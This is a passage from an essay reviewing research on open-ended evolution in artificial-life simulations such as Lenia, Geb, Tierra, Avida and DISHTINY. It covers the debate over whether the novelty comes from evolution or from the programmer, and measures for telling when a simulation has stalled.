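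This last rule led to extinction in one run of a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. Agents without a sense of direction sometimes wandered ashore, failed to find the water again and died there. After 125,000 steps, these deaths had moved nearly all the biomass to land. Too little was left in the sea to support a population, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

In a similar run where agents had a built-in compass, the population also shrank at first. At about step 150,000, some agents began to travel inland, eat the biomass their dead relatives had left, and return to the water. By step 200,000, they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and counted it as having evolved in a run if the free biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent from its peak. With a compass, mining evolved in all four runs at every world size from 256 by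 256 cells upwards. Without one, it evolved in one of four runs in the largest world.

The shape of the land also affected whether mining evolved. In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, agents with a compass evolved mining in all four runs on an island and on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake. The researchers suspect this is because agents on an island or isthmus can always get back to water by walking straight east or west, while no such simple rule works around a lake.

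Sight had a similar effect on foraging. In an all-water world, agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells moved less, ate more and formed larger, steadier populations than blind agents. The sighted agents attacked fairly rarely, and about three quarters of their attacks killed. Blind agents sometimes also had high kill rates, apparently because they gathered in clusters, so a high kill rate alone does not prove that hunting evolved.

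In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, says that the larger population of a large world is less likely to die out early from a harmful development, which leaves more time for useful behaviour to spread. He hopes that still larger worlds will produce behaviour comparable to that of an octopus or a bird, but says he does not know whether size is what is needed.

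The published runs give only limited support to this hope. In the beach run described above, mining appeared within the first tenth, and the population was largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. The experiments were designed to show which behaviours emerge under which conditions, so they don't directly test whether new ones would keep appearing. The agents were also limited to nine built-in actions, including attacking and reproducing. Evolution combined these actions in useful ways but could not add new ones.

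### Creatures made of patterns

Lenia goes further by not providing ready-made bodies or actions. It is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change in steps according to their surroundings. In the best-known cellular automaton, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either on or off. In Lenia a cell holds a value between 0 and 1, and the rule for updating it is

new A = A + G(K ∗ A), limited to the range 0 to 1.

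Here A is the cell's value, and K ∗ A is a weighted average of the values around it. The growth function G turns this average into an increase or decrease in A. With suitable settings, some patterns hold together, move, repair themselves or split into copies, and researchers treat them as creatures.

Until 2023, people or outside programs had usually chosen which Lenia creatures to copy. Chan (2023), in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, tried to run the whole evolutionary process inside the simulated world. His grid had 512 by 1,024 cells, each with three values instead of one. Fifteen averaging rules linked these values, and each had nine adjustable settings, so a creature's genome was 135 numbers. Chan stored these numbers in the cells the creature occupied and let them spread as it moved. Creatures with different genomes could meet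 in the same grid, and those that copied themselves and kept their space became more common.

The main danger was a mutant that expanded without limit and wiped out everything else, so Chan added an optional penalty based on the idea that oxygen reaches only a certain depth into a body. If a pattern had cells too far from empty space, the program randomly adjusted the pattern's settings in ways that tended to slow its growth. He seeded each world with copies of one self-replicating creature and tried two mutation rates, with and without the penalty.

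| Penalty | Mutation rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | Copies of the first creature filled the world, with no sign of further evolution |
| Off | High | Many different patterns, then a flickering "goo" with no separate individuals |
| On | Normal | Some variety, then extinction or takeover by patterns that expand along lines |
| On | High | Rapid takeover by sturdier line-shaped patterns |

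The line-shaped patterns avoided the penalty, presumably because a thin strand has hardly any interior. Selection favored the patterns that occupied space fastest, and these left no room for anything else. Chan called the experiments partly successful because diverse creatures evolved for a time, but said they had not achieved open-ended evolution.

One of his suggested remedies was to conserve mass, so that a pattern cannot grow without taking matter from elsewhere. Flow-Lenia, a variant of Lenia, already worked this way. Chan describes an unpublished Flow-Lenia run by Erwan Plantec that began with 144 species in a world of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The species competed for space, and some seemed to form partnerships. Conserving mass avoided the goo, but a few species and alliances eventually dominated, and most of the diversity was lost.

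In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues searched for worlds with interesting dynamics. In their version of Flow-Lenia, matter carries its own settings as it moves, and random mutations alter the settings in parts of the grid. When streams of matter with different settings meet, a competition rule determines which settings survive, based on how much matter each stream brings and how well its settings suit the location.

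The search program measures each finished world in several ways, including how much its data can be compressed and how strongly different sets of settings have increased their share of the matter. It then picks target values for these measurements, takes an earlier world that came close, mutates its settings and runs the result. The search covered significantly more of the range of possible measurements than random search. The worlds it found contained dense clumps resembling colonies, interactions that looked like feeding and, where walls divided the grid, something like one species splitting into two. Michel and colleagues reran a varied selection of worlds at six sizes and seven durations. Some larger worlds formed structures bigger than an entire original-sized world.

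Much of this variety comes from comparing different worlds, which the search program keeps and mutates. It doesn't show that any single world will go on producing new creatures. A large total for rising shares doesn't show this either, because two types that repeatedly displaced each other would also produce a large total.

### The worlds compared

| System | What gets copied | Size and duration | What evolved | Did novelty continue? |
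|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | The best at a set task | Several hundred creatures | Swimming, walking, jumping, following, competing for a block | Each run aimed at one set behaviour |
| Evolved eyes | Designs with high task scores | 16 agents per generation, mostly 50–100 generations | Eyelets, forward-facing eyes, lenses | No, until researchers allowed new mutations |
| PolyWorld | Creatures that survive and mate | – | Fleeing, fighting back, grazing, foraging, following | Unclear, and learning may explain the behaviour |
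| Geb | Organisms that mate before being killed | At most 400 organisms, about 200,000 steps in the 1998 example | Circling killers, then rebels | Unclear in 1998; later, complexity grew slowly as the limits rose |
| Kempner agents | Agents that gather enough resources | Over 60,000 agents, 2 million steps | Inland mining, foraging by sight, probably hunting | Largely stable after mining evolved in the beach run |
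| Chan's Lenia | Patterns that replicate and hold space | 512 × 1,024 cells, until takeover, saturation or extinction | Varied relatives of the first creature, then expanding patterns | No |
| Flow-Lenia search | Settings that win where matter meets | Many worlds, some rerun at six sizes and seven durations | Patterns resembling colonies, feeding and speciation | Variety across worlds, not shown to continue within one |

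## Does the novelty come from evolution or from the programmer?

In most of these worlds, people supplied a list of actions or body parts, and evolution combined them in ways nobody had planned. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch suspects that the programmers deserve the credit. "I doubt that any 'artificial evolution' has ever created knowledge," he writes. He counts useful information that nobody is aware of as knowledge, such as the information in genes for building an eye.

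### Deutsch's walking robot

Deutsch's example is a robot whose gait comes from artificial evolution. A programmer first has to choose a robot with legs, a language for describing its movements, and a score, such as the distance it covers. If the language has an instruction for swinging a leg forward, with adjustable speed and timing, then even a poor candidate already walks to some extent, and mutation and selection only have to tune it. The result may be a better gait than the programmer could write by hand, but the programmer had already put much of what it takes to walk into the language.

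In passages quoted in the blog post *What are we missing about the real workings of the evolutionary process?* (2019), Deutsch observes that once a robot's evolutionary program has achieved its aim, running it for longer brings no further improvement. He argues that we would expect this if all the knowledge in the robot had come from the programmer. He has the same doubt about organisms that evolve in virtual environments. The post also quotes an MIT Technology Review report that fits his suspicion. Network Tierra, a version of Ray's system for networked computers, started with a hand-designed organism made of two types of cell. The organism survived under natural selection, but no third cell type evolved.

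The fact that improvement stops is weaker evidence than Deutsch suggests. The search for the largest x² stops at 11111 because the task is complete, no matter how the algorithm got there, so the stop doesn't show where the earlier improvement came from. This explanation is harder to apply to worlds with no set task, so Deutsch's suspicion about the programmer's choices carries more weight there.

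An experimenter could test the suspicion by taking away the programmer's help. They would use a robot and a programming language that nobody designed with walking in mind, start from random code, and leave the set-up alone during the run. If the robot learned to walk, it would be hard to argue that the language already contained the gait. If it then did things nobody had asked for, Deutsch's other complaint would fail too.

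The Z80 experiments come fairly close to passing this test, though for copying rather than walking. Nobody designed that processor for evolution, yet self-copying programs still arose, even without its block-copy instructions. But the researchers had arranged for programs to meet and overwrite each other, so I would count this as a partial pass.

Deutsch sees a related obstacle to evolving artificial general intelligence, meaning a program that can think about anything people can. He thinks selection would need an automatic test of whether a candidate program thinks, and that nobody could write that test without already knowing how to write the program. This is a serious problem for evolving intelligence with an explicit fitness function, but not for selection in general, since human intelligence evolved without any such test.

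### Active information

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks have tried to measure how much the programmer contributes. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that life shows signs of an intelligent designer. In a 2009 blog post, *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, he presented their paper as support for intelligent design. The paper's mathematics can be judged separately from that claim.

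Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, illustrate their measure with a combination lock. It has five wheels with ten digits each, so there are 100,000 combinations, and someone who tries eight of them blindly has a probability of success p = 8/100,000. Now suppose we learn that every digit is even. Only 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability rises to q = 8/3,125. The paper defines three quantities:

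- endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty for a blind search (13.6 bits here)
- exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains with help (8.6 bits)
- active information, log₂(q/p), is the difference between them (5 bits).

If the tip is wrong and some of the digits are odd, the search does worse than blind guessing, so the active information is negative.

Evolutionary algorithms get their help from the fitness function. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a string of bits and the search begins with every bit wrong. The algorithm flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change only if the string is now closer to the target. The first flip always helps. When k of the L bits are still wrong, a flip helps with probability k/L, so the next improvement takes L/k flips on average. The expected total is therefore

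L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L).

For a string of 131 bits, this comes to about 715 flips, whereas blind guessing would need around 10^39 tries. The whole difference comes from a score that depends on the target, like the calls of "warmer" or "colder" that guide a child to a hidden object. Dembski and Marks make the same criticism of Richard Dawkins's demonstration of cumulative selection, in which random letters turn into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". They conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of new information.

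They base the general argument on a family of results that includes the no-free-lunch theorem. A small example shows why the theorem is true. If three candidates each score either 0 or 1, there are eight possible tables of scores, which we treat as equally likely. If we test the first candidate and it scores 1, four tables remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so the result gives us no reason to test one before the other. The same holds for larger sets of candidates and scores. Averaged over every possible table, all methods that never test a candidate twice do equally well, including one designed to move towards low scores.

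The theorem depends on that average. In nearly all possible tables, similar candidates score no more alike than unrelated ones. If living things faced such a table, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as drastic as replacing its whole genome with random letters. But most offspring with a new mutation are much like their parents. Even in the x² exercise, neighbouring numbers have similar squares. Dembski and Marks accept that an algorithm can beat the average on a particular class of problems, but they count the fit between algorithm and problem as information that somebody had to supply.

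Biologists and computer scientists mainly reply that in nature nobody had to supply the conditions that make selection work better than blind search. Because of ordinary physics and chemistry, a small change to a molecule usually has a small effect, and that is enough. Intelligent-design advocates can ask why physics is like that, but that question is about the origin of natural laws, which evolutionary theory does not have to explain.

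The dispute has gone on for years. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, extended their measure to the difficulty of finding a suitable search method. After Dembski presented the argument at the University of Chicago, he and his critics exchanged several posts, including *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) by the evolutionary geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English. English had earlier formulated one of the conservation results that Dembski and Marks rely on, so the critics do not object to the mathematics itself. In January 2026 Dembski was still applying the principle to the origin of life's forms, according to the Intelligent Design the Future podcast *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

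Active information is also a flawed measure of what the programmer knew, because it counts any improvement over a single blind guess, whatever the reason. By the paper's formula, making Q random tries instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits, as long as success remains unlikely. A thousand blind tries therefore add about 10 bits, although nobody has learned anything about the target.

It can be helpful when used with that in mind. In Knierim and colleagues' search for self-copiers, making half the bytes instructions contributed about 6 bits, while running the soup contributed only about 2.5. Dembski and Marks ask researchers to report how hard a problem is for blind search and how much their set-up helps, which seems reasonable even if one rejects everything they infer about biology.

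### Why nobody had evolved software by 2018

If evolution in a computer can create knowledge, it should be able to write a useful program. In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that it had never done so. He called a program nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He searched surveys of the field and its prize-winning results for a nontrivial program that had evolved from scratch without human help, and found none. The celebrated results were optimisations, such as improved antenna shapes, rather than new software.

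AI Programmer, one of the systems he criticised, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", which had stray characters after the working part. Evolving a program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million.

Yampolskiy considered a range of explanations:

| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers implemented evolution incorrectly | Highly unlikely, given thousands of researchers |
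| The algorithms leave out part of Darwin's theory | Then its supporters should specify the missing part and show that it works |
| A fitness function for software is too hard to write | Human programmers and natural evolution succeed despite the same difficulty |
| No general method can tell whether a program will halt | Human programmers face this too, and a time limit solves it |
| Nobody can prove that evolved programs are correct | Nobody proves most human-written software correct either |
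| Simulated environments are too simple | The internet and large virtual worlds are complex |
| Computers are not powerful enough | Very likely |
| No series of small improvements leads to a working program | Possible, but it would also cast doubt on the accepted origin of species |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, to consider only after discarding all the others |

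He kept the shortage of computing power as the main explanation. Yet he also concludes that software does not evolve because the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so a program cannot improve by small steps. This does not threaten evolutionary theory, although he lists a similar explanation as a threat. DNA tolerates small changes much better than ordinary code does, so evolution could fail on ordinary software and still account for animals.

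His answer about simple environments is also too hasty, because a complex virtual world helps only if the evolving programs can perceive its complexity and gain something from it. Other parts of the paper are weak, such as the suggestion that schoolchildren would know the most complex digital organism if digital evolution worked. He also wrote that nobody ran such systems for long because they soon stopped improving, but Channon's longest runs of Geb are a counterexample.

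The survey fairly summarized what random mutation had achieved in software by 2018. Yampolskiy challenged the field to prove him wrong, and later systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the mutations, have tested his claim. He had partly anticipated such systems. He predicted that genetic programming would result from advanced AI rather than lead to it, because an AI could serve as the fitness function that nobody knew how to write.

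### When the programmers were surprised

Evolved results often surprise programmers, which suggests that the programmers did not supply all the knowledge behind them. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes of such surprises, and in many of them the result scored well without doing what the programmer wanted. When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead of walking, and some turned somersaults to travel further. In another project, an algorithm called GenProg was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed.

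Charles Ofria had a similar problem in Avida that was harder to fix. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from copying themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He randomised the inputs, but then organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so they had a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

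The programmers clearly did not intend these tricks. But the stories also support Deutsch in one respect, because after each trick someone worked out what had gone wrong and changed the score or the simulator. Sims, for example, let his creatures settle before he started measuring their speed. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. A published walking creature may therefore depend a good deal on corrections that the paper doesn't mention.

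A robot that walked on its elbows is a better test because nobody had made a mistake in the score. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury, so they first used a simulator to evolve a large collection of gaits for it to try. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate for every combination of chosen features instead of a single winner. Here the features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground, and the best candidate was the fastest. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

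The researchers cannot have put this solution into the program knowingly, since they thought it impossible. Deutsch could point out that it was already among the movements they had allowed, but every possible program is also among the arrangements a programming language allows, and we do not credit the language's designers with writing them all. The knowledge of which movements work upside down came from trying them in the simulator. The researchers did contribute the legs, the simulated physics and the odd request to walk without using the feet. They also ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, which let the robot turn over without breaking the rule.

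In Adrian Thompson's experiment, the evolved design used effects that nobody had programmed. Thompson evolved circuits on a physical chip with reconfigurable connections, to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did so perfectly. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because subtle electromagnetic coupling linked those parts to the rest. The circuit also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory.

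I don't see how Thompson's choice of goal or representation could have contained this use of stray coupling. He specified which connections could change and what the output should be, but a human designer would not have considered the coupling and probably would not have known how to use it. He tested the circuits on the chip itself, so selection could pick out useful physical effects. I think the result is knowledge in Deutsch's sense, even if it is too fragile to be of much use elsewhere. But it is an awkward example for defenders of simulation, because a simulator that modelled only the intended logic would have had no stray coupling for selection to exploit.

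Surprise alone is a poor measure of how much evolution contributed. Lehman and colleagues define a surprising result as one that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so surprise depends partly on the experimenter. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, for instance, expected their two-wheeled robots to steer smoothly towards a light, but many evolved to spin towards it. They later found that a huge share of the possible settings produced spinning, while smooth steering required a delicate balance. They had unknowingly chosen a representation that made spinning easy to find.

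The surprising cases refute Deutsch's doubt if it means that evolved programs contain only what their programmers already knew. But they are consistent with his observation that improvement ends. The elbow-walking robot filled its place in the collection, and Thompson's circuit could not score any higher once it could tell the two signals apart.

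## How can one tell that a simulation has stalled?

Thompson's circuit had a score that showed when it was finished. A simulated world without a score has no such signal, and it never stops changing because mutation keeps producing new programs. To tell whether a run has stalled, an observer has to distinguish useful novelty from mere variation after watching for only a finite time.

### A counter for every component

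Mark Bedau and Norman Packard built their measure on persistence, because useful traits tend to last and useless ones usually disappear. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes a version in which the researcher first chooses what to count as a component of the system, such as a gene, a genotype or a whole family of species. A component's activity is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far.

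A component can also persist by luck. To find out how long components last by luck alone, Bedau and colleagues run a second, much simpler population called a neutral shadow. Whenever an organism is born in the simulation, a random member of the shadow reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random member of the shadow dies. The shadow therefore has the same births, deaths and mutation rate as the simulation but no natural selection. Low counts make up a larger share of the total in the shadow than in the simulation, and high counts make up a smaller share. The threshold is the count at which the two shares are equal. A component whose count exceeds it has probably lasted because it was useful.

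Suppose the threshold derived from the shadow is 5, and after ten steps the simulation contains three genotypes, A, B and C, which have persisted for 10, 4 and 1 steps. The diversity is 3, the total activity is 15 and the mean activity is 5. Only A has passed the threshold. B may be just as useful, but it hasn't yet persisted long enough to be distinguished from a genotype that survived by luck.

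One more quantity, new activity, shows whether useful components are still arriving. It adds up the counters that lie in a narrow band around the threshold and divides the sum by the diversity. With a band from 5 to 6, and no further births or losses of genotypes, the example develops like this:

| Step | A | B | C | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – | – | 5 | 5 |
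| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 0 |

New activity is zero at step 10 only because no genotype happens to be crossing the band, so a single reading means little. After step 15 it stays at zero permanently, and the simulation has stalled. Mean activity still rises by one per step because the old genotypes are getting older.

Bedau and colleagues sort long runs into three classes. Class 1 runs show no more adaptive activity than the shadow. In class 2, useful components keep arriving, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits. In class 3, they also keep arriving, and total activity grows without limit. A class 2 run has not strictly stalled, since it still produces adaptations, but the new ones replace earlier ones instead of adding to them.

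They applied the test to Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to the strings of letters they carry. When mutation was almost absent or almost certain, Echo behaved like its shadow model. With moderate mutation and frequent interaction it reached class 2, but it never reached class 3, because its diversity always levelled off. The fossil record did reach class 3, both for a set of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and for a set of 3,358 families of marine animals.

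The comparison is uneven because nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had adaptive value. They also acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity seem to grow faster than it did.

Bedau and colleagues also acknowledge that their counters cannot directly register a new kind of component, because the researcher chooses the components in advance. A count of cell types, for example, has no entry for the first multicellular animal. They expect such an event to show up indirectly, as a burst of activity among the cell types, but they saw no such burst in Echo.

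### Geb passes

Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. His *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* treats as components the parts of the rules that organisms actually use to grow their neural networks. Geb limits both the population and the size of the networks, so diversity could not increase forever, and total activity could keep growing only if the mean activity per component did. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million reproductions, the mean kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Three of the twenty runs failed, two because the population effectively died out and one because the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

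Channon found two faults in the test. First, the shadow evolves at random for millions of steps, so it eventually stops resembling the population it is meant to be compared with. Second, when diversity is limited, a single component that survives forever is enough to raise the mean without limit, much as genotype A does in the example above.

He fixed the first fault by resetting the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gained a point only if it survived the interval in the real run and disappeared from the shadow, and it lost a point if the reverse happened. For the second fault, he required the median activity to grow as well as the mean. Geb also passed the revised test, in 15 of 20 runs.

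Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues explain in *The MODES Toolbox* why doubts remained. Selection often preserves a component unchanged, and the counters record this the same way as selection for something new. A single ancient component cannot distort the median, but if just over half the components are old and well protected, the median will rise even though the rest of the population is evolving only within fixed limits.

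Researchers disagree about how easily a dull system could pass the test. Dolson and colleagues think it is fairly easy, citing work by Maley from 1999. Channon had already rejected Maley's two examples because one showed less new activity than its shadow and the other showed less mean activity than its shadow. He also noted that Stout and Spector had tried to get unlifelike systems through the test and failed. On that evidence, it is harder for a dull system to pass than Dolson and colleagues suggest. But Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) observe in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that the few models to have passed remain far less diverse and complex than nature, and they therefore question what the test measures.

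The most serious reservation seems to be Channon's own, that he still could not tell what Geb's later organisms were doing. The statistics show that components which help survival kept accumulating, but not what those components do or whether anyone would call the result a new behaviour.

### Tierra's programs got longer but no more complex

Complexity is an obvious alternative to counting survivors, although size is a poor guide to it, because a long program may be mostly junk. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured instead how much of a Tierra program its behaviour depends on. If a program has s instructions, from a language with N of them, and ω programs of that length behave in the same way, its complexity in bits is

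C = s log₂ N − log₂ ω.

If 20 specific positions in an 80-instruction program can each hold any of Tierra's 32 instructions without changing what the program does, then the number of equivalent programs, ω, is 32²⁰, and the complexity, C, is 400 − 100 = 300 bits, the equivalent of 60 instructions. Random gibberish has no complexity by this measure if we regard all gibberish as equivalent.

Standish also had to decide when two programs behave the same way. He took the programs from a long Tierra run, pitted each against every other in a fast simulator, and grouped those that had the same effects on their opponents. This left 26 types. Checking all 32²⁰ variants of a program is impossible, so he usually examined those up to two mutations away, and took random samples where very many were equivalent. The calculation still took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

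As in Ray's longest runs, long programs were at no disadvantage. The longest had 526 instructions by the time the system had executed 1.4 billion of the run's six billion instructions. A few of the 26 types show what happened to complexity:

| Length (instructions) | First appeared (millions of instructions executed) | Estimated complexity (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 70 |
| 45 | 2 | 37 |
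| 157 | 66 | 63 |
| 236 | 359 | 64 |
| 260 | 3,310 | 36 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34 |

None of the 26 was more complex than the initial 80-instruction program. These figures greatly weaken Ray's argument that the variety of lengths was evidence of open-ended evolution.

These results come from a single run, which Standish did not consider especially long, and he acknowledged that real complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code. The table also shows that a program's complexity score can be a poor guide to its importance. The program with 45 instructions is as long as Ray's first parasite and scores barely half as much as the original self-copier, yet the arrival of parasites was among the most important events in Tierra.

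### Four measures, and a case in which they disagree

Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a matter of degree, and think that attempts to class systems as either open-ended or not have been mostly unproductive. Their MODES toolbox measures four properties separately. Dolson had outlined these at a 2015 workshop in York, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues summarise in *Open-Ended Evolution*:

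- change: how much the make-up of the population alters over an interval
- novelty: how many entirely new strategies appear
- complexity: how much the most complex individual gains in complexity
- ecology: how much meaningful diversity increases.

Novelty requires change, but a population can change without producing anything new, for example by alternating between two old genotypes. Complexity and diversity cannot keep increasing unless new types keep arriving. Dolson and colleagues would like to add a fifth measure, for major transitions, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one.

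The toolbox reduces genomes to the positions that affect fitness and ignores types that do not survive long enough. It does this instead of using a neutral shadow, which is difficult to build for many systems. Dolson and colleagues tried the toolbox on Avida and on a family of artificial fitness landscapes, and the results matched what they already knew about both.

A study of the simulation DISHTINY shows why it helps to keep such measures separate. DISHTINY is a grid of 120 by 120 cells, each controlled by an evolving program. When a cell divides, it can keep the offspring in its own group or have it start a new one, and cells in medium-sized groups collect more resources. For *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) evolved 40 populations and studied one closely because its groups grew into a distinctive lopsided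 shape.

They ran it for 101 stretches of three hours each. After each stretch, they took the most common program in the lineage they were following and recorded what kind of body it grew. To measure its complexity, they disabled its instructions one at a time and counted those whose loss made it less competitive. To measure adaptation, they ran 20 contests between the program and the population from the previous stretch, and counted 18 or more wins as a gain in fitness.

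Ten distinct body forms appeared. One early form was less fit than its predecessors in every kind of contest, so it was new but not an improvement. Another, which grew in larger and symmetrical groups, came with a jump from 25 to 43 essential instructions. A much later form was simpler, with fewer than ten essential instructions where earlier ones had more than 30, yet one specimen was better adapted, beating the previous population in every kind of contest.

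The programs grew from 100 instructions to about 1,500, but the number of essential ones peaked at 48 around stretch 39 and then declined. An observer tracking only complexity would have declared a stall at that point. Six stretches later, a form evolved that had a second spurt of growth and was fitter than its predecessors in every kind of contest. Part of the decline may also be an artefact, because the simulation slowed as the programs grew, so contests of a fixed duration covered fewer steps and were less likely to reveal small differences in fitness. Moreno and colleagues picked this population for its unusual shape, so the case shows that a fitter form can evolve after measured complexity has started to fall, but not how often this happens.

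### What kind of novelty?

It is hard to tell whether a simulation has stalled partly because researchers disagree about what open-endedness means. Banzhaf and colleagues sorted the definitions into four groups: endless novelty, unbounded evolution, endless growth of complexity, and whatever is essential to life. They concluded that endless novelty is necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, while endless growth of complexity is sufficient but not necessary.

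"Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty" proposes defining novelty relative to a model, meaning a description of what a system contains and how it works. Variation is novelty that the existing model already covers. Innovation requires a change to the model, and emergence requires a change to the meta-model, which specifies what kinds of things a model may contain. In Tierra, a self-copier of a new length would be variation. The first parasite could count as innovation, because it doesn't fit a model in which every program copies itself. Emergence might be a group of programs that reproduced as a single individual. By this classification, a simulation may stall at one level while novelty continues at a lower one, and two researchers with different models can disagree about whether the same run has stalled without either being wrong.

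The participants in the York workshop also concluded that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution. Taylor and colleagues divide its signs into two groups. The first is continuing adaptive novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions, and improvements in the ability to evolve. The second is continuing growth in the complexity of the organisms or their interactions. They keep these signs separate from the mechanisms that might produce them, so that a researcher can report a stall without first explaining it.

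Some kinds of new adaptation are much easier to achieve than others. Channon told the workshop that a population of bit strings will produce new adaptations forever if longer strings are always fitter, which nobody would find interesting. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish quantitatively new adaptations, which belong to a class the researcher has already identified, from qualitatively new ones, which do not. Many of the systems discussed at York had shown only the quantitative kind, and the participants had no clear criterion for the qualitative kind. Tierra fails by either standard because, according to Taylor and colleagues, each of its runs eventually produced only new variants that were neutral, meaning that they made no difference to survival.

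### The boundedness illusion

However good the measure, a process that is slow or moves in rare jumps can look finished when the experiment ends, even though it isn't. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues point out that if someone had tracked the complexity of life on Earth during the hundreds of millions of years when every organism had a single cell, complexity would have appeared to have a strict limit.

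Taylor and colleagues use Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* as their standard of comparison. In it, 12 populations of the bacterium have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations in a simple environment where glucose is scarce. The bacteria's fitness rose by about 60 to 70 per cent in the first 50,000 generations. The gains slowed over time, but even in this simple environment the curve that fits best is a power law, which has no ceiling. Several populations also contain types whose success depends on how common they are, and one population produced a type so different that Taylor and colleagues say it amounted to a new species.

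Wiser and colleagues used the same two curves that earlier researchers had fitted to the bacteria, this time on digital organisms in Avida. With t for time and a and b as adjustable constants, they are

bounded: w = at/(t + b) + 1

unbounded: w = (bt + 1)ᵃ.

A bounded curve flattens out below a fixed ceiling, while an unbounded curve can slow down but never stops rising. Ten Avida populations evolved for 200,000 generations in a world that rewarded 77 logic tasks, and the bounded curve fitted the logarithm of their fitness much better in all ten. By the usual reasoning, this meant that fitness in Avida had a limit, unlike fitness in the bacteria.

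The researchers then used the most common genotype from each population to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations. Of these 100 runs, 17 exceeded the maximum fitness that the curve had predicted, and those 17 came from five of the ten populations. In the most extreme case, the original population had spent more than 100,000 generations at nearly constant fitness. Six of the ten runs started from it exceeded the predicted maximum, the best by a factor of more than 20 million.

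Factors this large are possible because a new task could immediately double an organism's fitness, and an organism could earn the reward for the same task up to ten times. The jumps also make smaller gains hard to see. In one continuation that looks flat on the graph, fitness rose by more than 35 per cent, about half of what the bacteria gained in 50,000 generations.

Wiser and colleagues also argue that a population's predicted ceiling cannot be an absolute limit if another population has already exceeded it. All the populations descend from one ancestor through organisms that could survive and reproduce, so a path of viable mutants connects any population to any other. This is correct, but the path may lead through organisms so unfit that no population would ever follow it. The other 83 runs stayed below their predicted ceilings, which we would expect whether the populations were stuck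 or needed more time.

The objection also applies to the activity statistics. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time. A quantity that keeps rising but ever more slowly, following a power law as the fitness of Lenski's bacteria does, would count as bounded. Some participants at York wanted to reverse the burden of proof and presume that simulations are unbounded until someone shows what limits them. Others thought the existing simulations lacked some necessary ingredient.

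A flat curve is weak evidence of a permanent limit, and a researcher who suspects a limit should run the system for longer or enlarge it, as Channon later did with Geb. Rising fitness is also weak evidence that a system hasn't stalled. Avida's record-breaking populations were still earning rewards from a human-written list of 77 tasks, and an organism could raise its fitness a thousandfold by performing one task ten times.

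## Why do the simulations stall?

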